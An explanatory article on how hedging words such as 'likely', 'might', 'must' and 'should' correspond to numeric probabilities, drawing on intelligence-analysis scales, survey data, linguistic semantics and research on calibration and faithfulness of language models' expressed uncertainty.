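# How language models' hedges such as "must", "should" and "likely" correspond to numeric probabilities

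## What does it mean for a hedge to match a probability?

A hedge is a word or phrase that marks how sure a speaker is, such as "likely", "might" or "I think". People use hedges because they can rarely compute a precise probability. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learned to write from human text and use the same words. If a chatbot answers that two medicines are "unlikely" to interact, the user turns the word into a rough probability and may act on it. Psychologists and linguists have studied for decades what probabilities people attach to such words. Computer scientists have more recently studied what probabilities models attach to them, and the harder question of whether the hedge a model writes is related to how reliable its answer is.

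Computer scientists usually write "epistemic marker" where others write "hedge". Some linguists use "hedge" only for words that weaken a claim and call phrases like "I am sure" strengtheners, but either kind can correspond to a probability, so the broad sense is more useful here. People also hedge for reasons other than doubt, such as politeness, so converting every "might" into a percentage will sometimes misrepresent how sure they are. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and models express uncertainty, gives the example "You might have misunderstood this paragraph", which a polite writer can use while feeling quite sure. People also hedge more when they talk to a manager or a teacher.

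### Which "must" and which "should"

An epistemic modal is a word such as "must", "should" or "might" used to express what the evidence supports. For example, someone who sees a light in a woman's window might conclude, "She must be home." Some of these words can also express a duty, as in the order "You must go home." Linguists call this use deontic, or more plainly, normative.

The same sentence can express either an inference or a rule. "He has to be in his office" could be a deduction or a rule about working hours, and only the context shows which. The linguist Kai von Fintel's encyclopedia entry *Modality and Language* compares two sentences with the same grammar, "He must not be home" and "He must not have any cake". The first is an inference and the second is a prohibition.

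Every modal sentence contains a plain statement, which linguists call the prejacent. In "it must be raining", the prejacent is "it is raining". The probability a hedge conveys is the probability that the prejacent is true. Only epistemic uses convey a probability in this sense. Cariani (2013), in *Epistemic and Deontic Should*, contrasts the epistemic "There should be beer in the fridge" with the deontic "You should bet on Barcelona". Our willingness to accept the first rises and falls with the probability that there is beer in the fridge. Our willingness to accept the second depends on the probability that Barcelona will win, not on the probability that you will place the bet.

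In an example from Cariani, Sam is a superstitious Barcelona fan who bets on his team unless he sees a rare pattern of clouds. His only aim in betting is to win money, and today Barcelona is slightly more likely to lose than to win. Sam will almost certainly bet on Barcelona, but it is false that he should. A researcher who collects every "should" from a chatbot's output therefore has to separate the uses that express probability from those that don't before assigning any numbers. For example, "You should see a doctor" gives advice without estimating how likely you are to go.

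Epistemic modals can be ordered by strength. von Fintel and Gillies (2010), in *Must . . . Stay . . . Strong!*, rank "It must be raining" above "It is almost certainly raining", followed by "presumably" and then "might". But this order doesn't determine the probability each phrase expresses, since 99, 95, 70 and 30% would fit it, and so would 100, 80, 55 and 2%.

### Five numbers for one "likely"

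Suppose a user asks a model when a minor bridge opened, and the model answers, "It likely opened in 1931." At least five different numbers could be relevant to whether that "likely" matches a probability, and researchers have compared most pairs of them, calling the relationship "matching" or "alignment." All the figures for the bridge are invented.

The word-to-number reading is the probability that a person or model assigns to a hedge when asked what it means. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) get it by asking a model to estimate, as a single integer from 0 to 100, the probability that the event described by the word will happen. The prompt doesn't mention any topic. If the model returns 75 for "likely", its word-to-number reading of "likely" is 75%.

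Suppose the user also has a reading of "likely" and takes it to mean about 70%. Researchers who score whole sentences call this quantity decisiveness, which is how sure a sentence sounds to a reader from its wording alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bridge sentence therefore has a decisiveness of 0.70. A second language model is often used in place of a human reader.

Stated confidence is a percentage or score that the model gives for its own answer. Asked how sure it is about 1931, the model answers 90%. This number is easy to collect and score, which may be why so much research uses it. In the 53 papers that Ulmer and colleagues surveyed, 61% of the methods had models express uncertainty in numbers, and only 19% dealt with hedges that occur naturally in an answer.

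Measured confidence is how sure the model is as estimated from outside, without taking its word for it. The usual technique is repeated sampling. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so researchers put the same question to it many times and count how often the new answers contradict the first one. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use a measure that comes down to

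$$\text{measured confidence} = \frac{k - c}{k}$$

where $k$ is the number of new answers and $c$ is how many of them contradict the original one. "In the spring of 1931" does not contradict "1931", so a change of wording costs nothing. If the model repeats 1931 in six samples out of ten and gives other years in the remaining four, its measured confidence is 0.6.

Another method, which takes less computation, uses token probabilities. A model generates text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token, so the probabilities of the tokens it chose give a rough score for the whole answer. However, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that commercial systems typically hide these probabilities and that the score changes when the same answer is worded differently.

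The last number is the share of answers that are correct. Measuring it takes a batch of questions, since a single answer is either right or wrong. Suppose the model behaves the same way on 100 questions about minor bridges, with "likely" in each answer, and an answer key shows that 50 are right, so the share is 50%. This is the only one of the five numbers that depends on the facts about the bridges.

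In word choice, the reverse of reading, a person or model picks a hedge for a given probability or degree of confidence. Petridis and colleagues test this by giving a model a number and asking for the word that fits. In a separate query, they give the model that word, ask for a number, and measure how far the second number is from the first. The numbers can differ without any inconsistency. For example, if a model's only word for everything from 65 to 85 is "likely", 66 can come back as 75. But a model's word choices can also contradict its readings, even when each seems sensible alone.

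### Which gap is which failure

Most of the comparisons concern either faithfulness or calibration. Faithfulness is agreement between how sure a model sounds and its measured confidence. Calibration is agreement between expressed confidence and how often the answers are correct, so 45 in 100 answers given with 45% confidence should be right. Yona and colleagues describe calibration as comparing confidence with the external world, and faithfulness as comparing it with the model's internal state. Faithfulness can therefore be measured without knowing the correct answers.

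| Comparison | Numbers | Gap in points | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reading of "likely" and user's reading | 75 and 70 | 5 | Shared meaning |
| How sure the sentence sounds and measured confidence | 70 and 60 | 10 | Faithfulness of the word |
| Stated and measured confidence | 90 and 60 | 30 | Faithfulness of the number |
| How sure the sentence sounds and share correct | 70 and 50 | 20 | Calibration of the word |
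| Stated confidence and share correct | 90 and 50 | 40 | Calibration of the number |
| Measured confidence and share correct | 60 and 50 | 10 | Calibration of the measurement |
| Model's reading of "likely" and its stated confidence | 75 and 90 | 15 | The model's word and number disagree |

A disagreement between a model's word and its number is not one of the three named kinds of failure. Going by its own interpretation of "likely", a model that is 90% sure should have picked a stronger word. Either the word or the number is off, and we can't tell which from the comparison alone.

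Faithfulness and calibration conflict whenever a model's measured confidence is itself miscalibrated. Suppose a model's measured confidence in a set of answers is 60%, but past scores show that only half of such answers are right. If the model states 60%, the number is faithful but 10 points too high. Engineers could get it to state 50% instead, which would be calibrated but unfaithful. This conflict also arises when a model gives the same wrong year again and again. Yona and colleagues call such confident errors "honest mistakes" and think that only more knowledge can remove them.

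The user can also close a gap by interpreting the hedge differently. Someone who has used this model for months may learn to read its "likely" as 50%. For that user the word is now perfectly calibrated, although the model hasn't changed, and the sentence conveys a probability 10 points below the model's measured confidence.

Researchers usually sum up calibration over a whole test with the expected calibration error. They sort $n$ answers into bins $B_1$ to $B_M$ by confidence, take the distance between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weight it by the size of the bin:

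$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The 100 bridge answers all have 90% confidence, so they fall into one bin and the error is |0.50 − 0.90| = 0.40. A model can have a low error even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, an ability Yona and colleagues call discrimination. For example, a model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an error of zero. Similarly, a model that puts "probably" in front of every answer may be well calibrated on average, but the word doesn't help users judge which answers are more likely to be right.

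### Reading a hedge and using it

The probability a model gives when asked what "likely" means may not match its confidence when it uses the word. The bridge model gives 75%, but its measured confidence when it uses "likely" is 60%, and half of those answers are wrong.

The reading prompt contains nothing to be unsure about, so a model can answer it from what human texts convey about the word. The model may still use the word differently in its own answers. For use to match reading, the model needs an internal signal that tracks how likely a given answer is to be wrong, that signal has to guide the choice of word, and other influences on the wording must not interfere, though they often do. Ulmer and colleagues put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models while varying the role the model had to play, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. With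 the same questions, changing the role changed both how the models expressed uncertainty and how well those expressions tracked correct answers.

A model may also hedge so rarely that how it interprets hedges matters little. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked ChatGPT to identify news articles from snippets. ChatGPT answered incorrectly 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses.

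Researchers have to infer how a model uses a hedge from its answers to questions. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) take the answers that contain a hedge and compute the share that are correct. They stress that this differs from the usual idea of what a hedge means. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) average the measured confidence of the sentences that contain the hedge. For the bridge model's "likely", the first method gives 50% and the second 60%.

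Both methods allow for a model that uses hedges in its own way. As Liu and Cohan point out, a model might write "perhaps" whenever its confidence is high. That would confuse an ordinary reader, but if the model did it consistently, someone with a table converting its hedges to probabilities could still interpret them. Disagreement with human readings is therefore weak evidence that a model's hedges carry no information.

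Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, build such a table by fitting a value to each hedge so that the values best predict which of a model's answers are correct. For OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of science questions, the fitted value for "very likely" was 0.355, while people on average read the phrase as 0.853. Petridis and colleagues instead asked 19 models, including GPT-4o, what probability each hedge conveys, and most gave figures close to the human ones. Together, the two studies suggest that GPT-4o interprets "very likely" much as people do but uses it differently in its own answers.

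But the exact values aren't very reliable. The same table gives plain "likely" a value of 0.000, which would mean that GPT-4o is never right when it uses the word, and gives "very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" the same value, 0.355. These values seem to reflect sparse data more than differences in meaning. Duan and colleagues fitted the values on 300 questions per dataset and acknowledge that those for rare hedges are unstable.

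If we measure a hedge's probability by how often the answers it accompanies are correct, the result depends partly on the test, even with plenty of data. The same "likely" will precede more wrong answers on a hard exam than on an easy one. Across seven models and seven datasets, Liu, Zong and colleagues found that how often answers with a given hedge were correct correlated with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset, with an average correlation of about 0.76.

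## What numbers do people attach to "likely", "possible" and "unlikely"?

To judge whether a model reads "likely" as people do, we need to know how people read it. The first widely published work on the question came from the CIA. In March 1951 its analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), recalls that a State Department official then asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65%, much higher than the official had understood. When Kent asked the other board members who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, their figures ranged from 20 to 80%.

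Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a scale to prevent this. They first picked eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but intelligence is seldom good enough to justify such fine distinctions. So they started again from the numbers and kept five grades: "almost certain" at 93% (±6 points), "probable" at 75% (±12), "chances about even" at 50% (±10), "probably not" at 30% (±10) and "almost certainly not" at 7% (±5). "Likely" counted as a synonym of "probable", and "unlikely" of "probably not". Kent's own note to readers, however, explains "unlikely" as about one chance in four, rather than 30%.

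Kent had more trouble with stacked hedges. If "we believe" and "likely" each meant 75%, "we believe it likely" would mean 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. Writers rarely intend that. They add "we believe" out of modesty, so Kent would have based the odds on "likely" alone.

David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion to Kent's article, reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. Wark counted a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of answers fell within 10 percentage points of the most common one. Only 16 of 41 phrases met this standard, including "likely", most often put at 70%, and "unlikely", most often put at 20%. "Possibly", "must" (most often 80%) and "should" (most often 70%) did not. The policy officers, who read the reports, tended to give lower numbers than the analysts who wrote them.

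### A stable order and a wide spread

Different groups of people give similar average probabilities for most hedges. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, pooled 20 studies covering 52 expressions, with respondents including students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. The averages for most expressions differed only modestly between studies, even though the questions and instructions varied. The averages for "always" (98%) and "certain" (95%) were slightly below 100%.

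Studies agree more on the order of probability expressions than on their numeric values. In *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, Kong, Barnett and Mosteller asked physicians, medical students and other professionals to give a numeric probability for a symptom described with each of 12 expressions. The three groups gave almost the same medians. For the seven expressions also compared with an earlier study, the order was the same but the values differed.

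Two recent surveys also show how much answers vary between individuals. *Perception of Probability Words* (Fagen-Ulmschneider, 2019), from the University of Illinois, surveyed 123 people, mostly undergraduates, about 17 phrases. Kucharski's *CAPphrase* contains answers from a much larger online quiz, which Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, used to compute medians and ranges for 5,174 people and 19 phrases. Neither sample is representative. Most quiz takers were well-educated native English speakers, and many probably work with forecasts or statistics.

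| Word | Wark: analysts' most common answer (share within 10 points of it) | Fagen-Ulmschneider: median (middle 50% of answers) | Thimons, from the quiz: median (middle 80% of answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain(ly) | 90 (99%) | 95 (90–98) | 95 (90–99) |
| Highly likely | 90 (80%) | 90 (80–95) | 90 (75–95) |
| Probable, probably | 75 (90%) | 70 (60–75) | 75 (60–85) |
| Likely | 70 (83%) | 70 (65–75) | 75 (60–85) |
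| Better than even | 60 (78%) | 60 (55–60) | 60 (51–65) |
| About even | not asked | 50 (50–50) | 50 (50–50) |
| Might | 50 (66%) | not asked | 40 (15–60) |
| Possibly | 50 (53%) | not asked | not asked |
| Unlikely | 20 (80%) | 20 (10–30) | 20 (5–30) |
| Improbable | not asked | 10 (5–22.5) | 10 (1–30) |
| Highly unlikely | not asked | 5 (5–10) | 5 (1–20) |

The typical values have barely changed in about sixty years. The five-point differences between columns mean little because people round, and 86% of the answers that Fagen-Ulmschneider collected end in 0 or 5. The spread among people's answers matters more. If a writer means 85% by "likely" and a reader takes it as 60%, they are 25 points apart, yet both are within the middle 80% of quiz answers.

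Some of this spread comes from consistent differences between people in how they use a word. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, showed people pairs of spinners with probabilities marked as coloured areas, and asked which of the two a given word described better, and by how much. From the answers they computed a membership function for each person and word, which gives every probability a score from 0 (the word doesn't fit at all) to 1 (it fits perfectly). For one reader, "likely" might score 1 at 75%, 0.5 at 60% and 0 at 30%. The functions differed a lot between people, but the differences were stable, so someone who reads "likely" as a higher number than others do will probably still do so next month.

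Individual people are also imprecise about what these phrases mean to them. Kucharski's quiz asked people to give phrases numbers and to pick the stronger of two phrases. *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026), an analysis of both sets of answers by the AI model Claude Fable 5, found that ranking the phrases by people's choices gave almost the same order as ranking them by their median numbers, with a rank correlation of 0.995. But individuals' choices didn't always match their own numbers. The two agreed 99% of the time when someone's numbers for a pair of phrases were more than 40 points apart, and 73% of the time when the gap was under five points. A table that gives each word a single number, such as the 115-word lookup table built for VOCAL, an attempt to improve models' hedging, therefore leaves out both the differences between people and the inconsistency within each person.

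### Why "possible" splits readers

Mosteller and Youtz singled out "possible" as the exception because it had distinctly different meanings for different people. Answers cluster near 0% and near 50%, which an average hides. For example, if three readers in ten answer 5% and the other seven answer 50%, the mean is 36.5%, though no reader gives an answer near that. This mean is close to the human average of about 37% that Petridis and colleagues use as their benchmark.

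Kent described two uses of "possible" that would produce such a split. Some people use it when an event is neither certain nor impossible and they can't say more about the odds. Others put it last in the series "certain, probable, possible", where it means a low probability, perhaps below 20 or 30%. A reader who has the first use in mind and must give a number may well choose 50%, the middle of the range. A reader who has the second in mind will choose a low number. So will a reader who reports only the minimum the speaker is committed to, since any chance above zero makes "it's possible" true. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from Kent's observation of how colleagues wrote, not from an experiment.

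The way researchers record answers can add to the cluster at 50%. Wark let people mark several adjacent figures and entered the mean, so someone who thought "possibly" covered 10 to 90% was recorded as 50%, the same as someone who thought it meant exactly 50%.

Adding an adjective to "possibility" doesn't make it much more precise. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports that "realistic possibility" had the widest spread of any phrase in the quiz. The middle 80% of answers ran from 25% to 80%, with a median of 60%, although British intelligence officially defines the phrase as 40–50%. Kent had already urged analysts never to put an adjective in front of "possibility".

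### "Unlikely" is more extreme than "likely"

In the human averages that Petridis and colleagues use, the values for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%. They would add up to 100% if the two words were equally far from 50%. If "likely" were 70%, for example, "unlikely" would be 15%, so "likely" would be 30 points from certainty and "unlikely" 15 points from impossibility. "Probable" and "improbable" add up to 84%, and "very likely" and "very unlikely" add up to 93%.

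A rule of thumb from Mosteller and Youtz produces the same gap. They found that adding "very" or a negation roughly halves the distance to the relevant end of the scale. If a word has the value $p$, then

$$\text{very} = 100 - \frac{100-p}{2}, \qquad \text{negated} = \frac{100-p}{2}$$

If "likely" means 70, the rule puts "very likely" at 85 and "unlikely" at 15, so "likely" and "unlikely" sum to 85. The rule can be checked against means that Thimons computed from newer data. "Likely" averaged 72.6, so the rule predicts 86.3 for "highly likely", and the actual mean was 85.3. For "improbable", it predicts 14.3, and the mean was 13.4. The fit is worse for "unlikely", where the rule predicts 13.7 and the mean was 19.

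How far the average readings of "likely" and "unlikely" fall short of adding up to 100 depends on the study. The shortfall is about 8 points in the quiz data. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, in *Verbal probabilities* (2019), surveyed members of the public, just over half of them Australian, and found averages of 75 and 22 for the bare words, for a total 3 points short of 100. When the same words appeared in sentences from intelligence reports, the averages were 73 and 29, which add up to 102. The 15-point figure comes from one older pool of studies and shouldn't be treated as a constant.

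Where the asymmetry exists, it makes a moderate risk hard to put into words. Kent pointed out that a 30% chance of something important deserves attention, but calling it "unlikely" sounds far more dismissive than the writer intends. The quiz medians have the same gap, with "unlikely" at 20%, "might happen" at 40%, and no phrase in between.

Interpretations of negative phrases also vary more, at least when the phrases appear in sentences. Wintle and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" but 13 for "likely" and "very likely". They suggest that positive phrases direct attention to reasons the event would happen, while negative phrases direct it to the event not happening, without indicating what would happen instead. People may also get less practice at judging unlikely events, because they notice what happens more than what doesn't.

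The evidence is weaker for words on their own. In the quiz, the standard deviations were 11.3 for "unlikely" and 10.3 for "likely", but answers varied slightly less for "improbable" than for "probable". Misreading may account for part of the difference elsewhere. Kucharski removed extreme answers before his analysis because some people seemed to have read "highly unlikely" as "highly likely". If one person in a hundred answers 90 and everyone else answers 5, that alone gives a standard deviation of about 8.5 points.

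The middle 80% of quiz answers spans 25 percentage points for both "unlikely" (5 to 30%) and "likely" (60 to 85%). But the top of the "unlikely" range is six times the bottom, while the top of the "likely" range is less than one and a half times the bottom. A sixfold difference in risk matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to accept a side effect.

Phrases that people assign the same probability can also lead to different decisions. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same probability.

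### How the event changes the reading

The number people attach to a hedge also depends on the event it describes. Ulmer and colleagues summarise a 1986 experiment by Wallsten and colleagues in which people gave the same expressions higher probabilities when the events were common than when they were rare. On this pattern, people would read "snow is likely" as a higher probability in January than in April.

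The meaning of the word may not have changed in such cases. Readers might give a lower number because they think the forecaster means a lower probability by "likely" in April, or because they understand the forecaster but don't quite believe the forecast. Asking what the speaker meant, instead of how probable the event is, should reduce the effect of disbelief, though a 94-person study by Belem and colleagues still found that readers' own beliefs had a small effect.

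People also read a hedge as conveying a higher probability when the outcome is more severe. In an experiment by Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), people took "possible" to convey a higher probability when a patient might develop deafness than when the condition was insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. The researchers attribute this to politeness, since a hedge can also soften bad news. A patient who suspects the doctor of being tactful will adjust the probability upwards, especially when the news is worse. This adjustment would be sensible, since Ulmer and colleagues cite evidence that speakers hedge more when the consequences are serious.

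### What happened when institutions fixed the numbers

Readers don't always follow a published scale. Kent stopped trying to get his adopted after colleagues ignored it, laughed at it or objected that it gave language a false precision. Fagen-Ulmschneider recounts a later test in which 23 NATO officers who knew Kent's scale put numbers on sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia." Their answers didn't follow the scale.

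The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines "likely" as above 66%, "very likely" as above 90% and "unlikely" as below 33%. David Budescu and colleagues tested how the public reads sentences from IPCC reports. In their results, as reported by Wintle and colleagues, readers' average estimates were 54% for "likely" and 44% for "unlikely". Without the definitions, 21% of estimates fell inside the IPCC's range. A separate table of definitions didn't help (19%), and printing the range beside the word raised the figure only to 30%.

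The scale itself may be part of the problem. Its ranges overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", and many readers won't guess that "likely" extends to 100%. Another experiment that Wintle and colleagues cite found that readers came closer to the intended meaning when the range was written as "66–100%" instead of ">66%". Readers also have strong views on climate change, and their answers correlated with those views.

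The American intelligence scale, ICD 203, gives terms ranges that don't overlap, such as 55–80% for "likely" and 5–20% for "very unlikely". Wintle and colleagues randomly assigned 924 people to four versions of the same eight sentences and asked for the lowest and highest probabilities the writers could have meant, and a best estimate. They scored each answer by how much its range overlapped with the official one. For an answer of 1–15% and an official range of 5–20%, the shared part is 10 points and the total span is 19, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

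| How readers could see the official range | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| By clicking on a link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| By moving the mouse over the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people with a link clicked on it, and those who did used it for about two of the eight sentences. This explains only part of the result, since the overlap was still just 44% among people who had clicked at least once. People seem to need the number in view as they read, and even then almost a fifth of best estimates fell outside the range.

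Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, instead built a scale from the numbers people already attach to each phrase, choosing the range boundaries that produced the most agreement. Their scale conveyed the intended meaning better than the IPCC's, but it can't remove the differences between individuals because it still assigns one range to each phrase.

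Writers may resist adding numbers. Ulmer and colleagues note that speakers tend to prefer words while listeners prefer numbers, although this varies with the setting. Wintle and colleagues describe an eight-year trial in which analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit wrote phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts objected at first that readers would mistake the figures for scientific calculations. They got used to this, and the unit's members paid closer attention to the judgements behind the numbers.

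## What do "likely", "might" and "should" say about probability?

Surveys put "likely" at about 70%, but an average doesn't tell us whether someone who calls a 55% chance "likely" has said something false. Linguists and philosophers have tried to work out which probabilities make a hedged sentence true. Many of them use a threshold rule, which makes a hedged claim true when the probability of the embedded claim (the prejacent), given the evidence, reaches the hedge's cut-off. Del Pinal, in *Probabilistic semantics for epistemic modals*, states the rule in a general form, which for "likely" comes to

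$$\text{likely}(p) \text{ is true} \iff \Pr(p \mid \text{evidence}) \ge \theta_{\text{likely}}$$

where $p$ is the embedded claim and $\theta_{\text{likely}}$ is the cut-off, which can change with the context. "Probably" works in the same way. A natural first guess is that both words need a probability just above one half, since nobody says that a fair coin will probably land heads. On this rule, two independent events with a 70% chance each are both likely, but it isn't likely that both will happen, because the chance of that is only 49%.

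Herbstritt and Franke (2018), in *Complex probability expressions & higher-order uncertainty*, estimated probability cut-offs for hedges from a game about an urn of ten red and blue balls. Players saw some of the balls and completed the sentence "The next ball will … be red" with one of five hedges. Other players read a hedge and guessed how many balls were red. The estimated cut-offs were 0.25 for "possibly", 0.55 for "probably" and 0.95 for "certainly", which means that "possibly" needs at least three red balls, "probably" at least six and "certainly" all ten. The cut-offs are less precise than they look, because with ten balls the chance of red can only be a multiple of 10%. Any cut-off from 50% to just under 60% would make "probably" true of the same urns, and 0.55 is the middle of that range.

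A cut-off near one half is compatible with an average reading of 70 or 75%, because the cut-off is only the bottom of the range. *Talking about probability* (2015), a conference abstract about the word "probable", gives a formula for what a listener should expect. If there are $n$ possible outcomes and the listener has no other information, hearing that one of them is "probable" should lead to an estimate of

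$$\theta + \frac{1-\theta}{n}$$

With two outcomes and a cut-off of 0.5, this is 0.75, which is close to what people say in surveys.

### A favourite with a 40% chance

Suppose Ann runs a race against ten others. She has a 40% chance of winning and they have 6% each. Many people would accept "Ann is likely to win", since no other runner comes close. But if "likely" means a probability above one half, that sentence is false and "Ann is likely to lose" is true. If we replace the ten others with a single rival who has a 60% chance, "Ann is likely to win" sounds wrong, although her chance is still 40%.

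Experiments with similar cases support this intuition. In *Talking about probability*, 425 people read about a game show with two to five candidates, where the host picks the winner by drawing one of 100 balls, each with a candidate's name on it. Candidate A always has 40 balls, and A's rivals split the other 60 about equally, so a single rival has 60 balls and four rivals have about 15 each. People were more willing to accept "The winner is probably candidate A" when there were more candidates, even though A's chance of winning was always 40%.

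People also call outcomes "likely" at probabilities much lower than 40%. In *What is a “likely” amount?*, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022) told people that an exam question would come from a bank of 100 questions about eight countries, and showed them how many questions covered each country.

| Topic of the question | Chance | Chance if all eight countries were equal | People who called it "likely" |
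|---|---|---|---|
| The United Kingdom | 25% | 12.5% | 89% |
| Russia | 20% | 12.5% | 79% |
| Canada, France, Germany or Italy | 25% | 50% | 40% |

The first and last rows have the same probability, so no single cut-off can explain why people treated them so differently. In another of their experiments, people saw a graph of sea-level forecasts. They agreed more strongly that a rise of 100–109 cm (a 15% chance) was "likely" than that a rise of less than 100 cm (a 42% chance) was. Teigen and colleagues conclude that people use "likely" for typical outcomes. Misreading the graphs doesn't seem to be the cause, at least in the exam experiment, where people who passed all the comprehension checks answered much like those who didn't.

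The threshold rule is consistent with these results if the cut-off depends on the number of outcomes. The simplest version sets the cut-off at an even share, which would be 9% in the race with eleven runners. This fits both the table and the sea-level results, where the graph had 13 bars, one for 100–109 cm and six for the range below 100 cm. But it seems too lenient, because a runner with a 10% chance would be "likely" to win even against a favourite with 40%. In the game-show data, even shares also predicted people's answers less well than cut-offs chosen to help listeners estimate the speaker's degree of belief (a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.94).

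The words people choose for an outcome's probability also depend on how strong its closest rival is. In *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect*, Windschitl and Wells (1998) asked people to imagine holding 21 of the 88 tickets in a raffle with five other players. In one version, the other players held between 12 and 15 tickets each. In the other, one of them held 52. On a verbal scale from "impossible" (0) to "certain" (10), people rated their chance of winning at 6.1 in the first version and 5.3 in the second. Both versions had the same number of players, so a cut-off that depends only on the number of outcomes can't explain the difference. When people gave percentages instead, their estimates of about 33% and 31% didn't differ significantly.

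The change in verbal ratings has two possible explanations. Linguists who favour the threshold rule suppose that strong rival outcomes raise the cut-off for "likely". Windschitl and Wells think people get a gut feeling of certainty from comparing an outcome with its strongest rival, and that verbal scales measure this feeling while numeric scales prompt people to calculate. The feeling can also affect people's choices. When 80 people chose between two real raffles with equal odds, 65% avoided the one in which a single person held several places. This supports the second explanation, though both could be true.

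The 70% from surveys applies best to events that either happen or don't, but a bridge's opening year has dozens of possible values. If a model assigns a 40% probability to 1931 and no more than 6% to any other year, "It likely opened in 1931" is ordinary English. A user who doesn't know about the other years may still take the sentence to mean 70%. Even people who have seen the whole distribution make this mistake. In studies by Teigen and colleagues, participants marked a range of building costs as "likely" and then put its probability at 60–70%, when the graph often showed less than 50%. A test that scores the bridge sentence at 0.70 would therefore show a 30-point gap, even though the model used "likely" much as a person would.

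### Does any chance at all make "might" true?

"Might" is clearly weaker than "likely", but theorists disagree about how weak it is. On the simplest view, "it might rain" is true if the chance of rain is above zero. This makes it true that someone with one lottery ticket might win the jackpot, but it also makes nearly every other "might" claim true, including that a meteorite might have destroyed your parked bicycle.

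Others think "might" requires a chance worth taking into account. One way to capture this is to raise the cut-off for "might". Most theorists want "it might rain" to be true exactly when "it must be dry" is false, so if "must" needs a probability above 95%, "might" needs at least about 5%. That rules out the meteorite. Del Pinal instead keeps the cut-off at zero but calculates the probability assuming that things are normal in relevant ways. This also rules out the meteorite, since meteorites don't normally hit bicycles. The two proposals differ on small, ordinary risks. If the forecast gives a 2% chance of rain, "it might rain" is false with a 5% cut-off but true on Del Pinal's view, as long as rain on such a day doesn't count as abnormal.

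The linguist Deniz Rudin defends the simplest view, that "might" only means the chance is above zero. Suppose one person says that Paul might come to the party, and another replies, "Yeah, he might, but it's extremely unlikely." The reply should sound contradictory if "might" requires a substantial chance. Rudin argues that listeners infer the chance is large enough to matter because the speaker bothered to mention it, and that the reply cancels this inference. In *May or Might?*, Karawani and Waldon asked 240 people to rate similar replies, and those with "might" averaged 5.6 out of 7 for naturalness. This evidence isn't decisive because, as Karawani and Waldon point out, someone who repeats another person's "might" may not fully endorse it.

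The urn game seems to be evidence against this, since it estimated that players used "possibly" only when at least three balls in ten were red. But that estimate may reflect the other hedges available as much as the meaning of "possibly". Players had only five hedges to choose from, including "probably not". A player who saw two red balls in ten could say that the next ball would "probably not" be red, which is more informative than "possibly".

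Karawani and Waldon also tested an old claim that "may" is stronger than "might". They took ten sentences from a corpus of American English, such as one about confounding factors that "may have skewed" a study, and swapped the modal. Raters judged how likely the speaker considered the embedded claim to be, and how certain the speaker was.

| Modal | Average likelihood | Average certainty |
|---|---|---|
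| May | 60.2 | 54.7 |
| Might | 54.8 | 46.7 |
| Could | 55.0 | 46.3 |

The differences between "may" and "might" were statistically significant, but they didn't show up in two follow-up experiments. In one of these, "Yeah, it may be, but it's extremely unlikely" sounded as natural as the version with "might". People may associate "may" with formal writing and therefore with authority. The choice can also be a matter of tact. English speakers whom Karawani and Waldon consulted felt that a doctor who tells colleagues "This might be cancer" is less sure than one who says "may". When the doctor was talking to the patient's family, they took "might" as a gentler way to break the news, not as a sign that the doctor was less sure. A difference of five points between the two words is therefore too small and unstable to rely on.

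All three averages are near or above 50%, much higher than any proposed cut-off for "might". As with "likely", the number people give for a word differs from the lowest probability at which they would accept it.

### "Should" and the normal course of events

Linguists call "must" and "have to" strong necessity modals, and "should" and "ought to" weak necessity modals. The obvious way to explain the difference is to give "should" a lower cut-off, such as 80% where "must" has 95%. The following sentences are a problem for that idea:

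- The parcel should be here by now, but it isn't.
- The parcel must be here by now, but it isn't.

The first sentence is fine, but the second, with "must", sounds contradictory. A lower cut-off can't explain the difference, because once the speaker knows that the parcel isn't there, the probability that it is there is zero, which is below any cut-off. "The parcel is probably here, but it isn't" sounds just as bad as the sentence with "must", as the threshold rule predicts.

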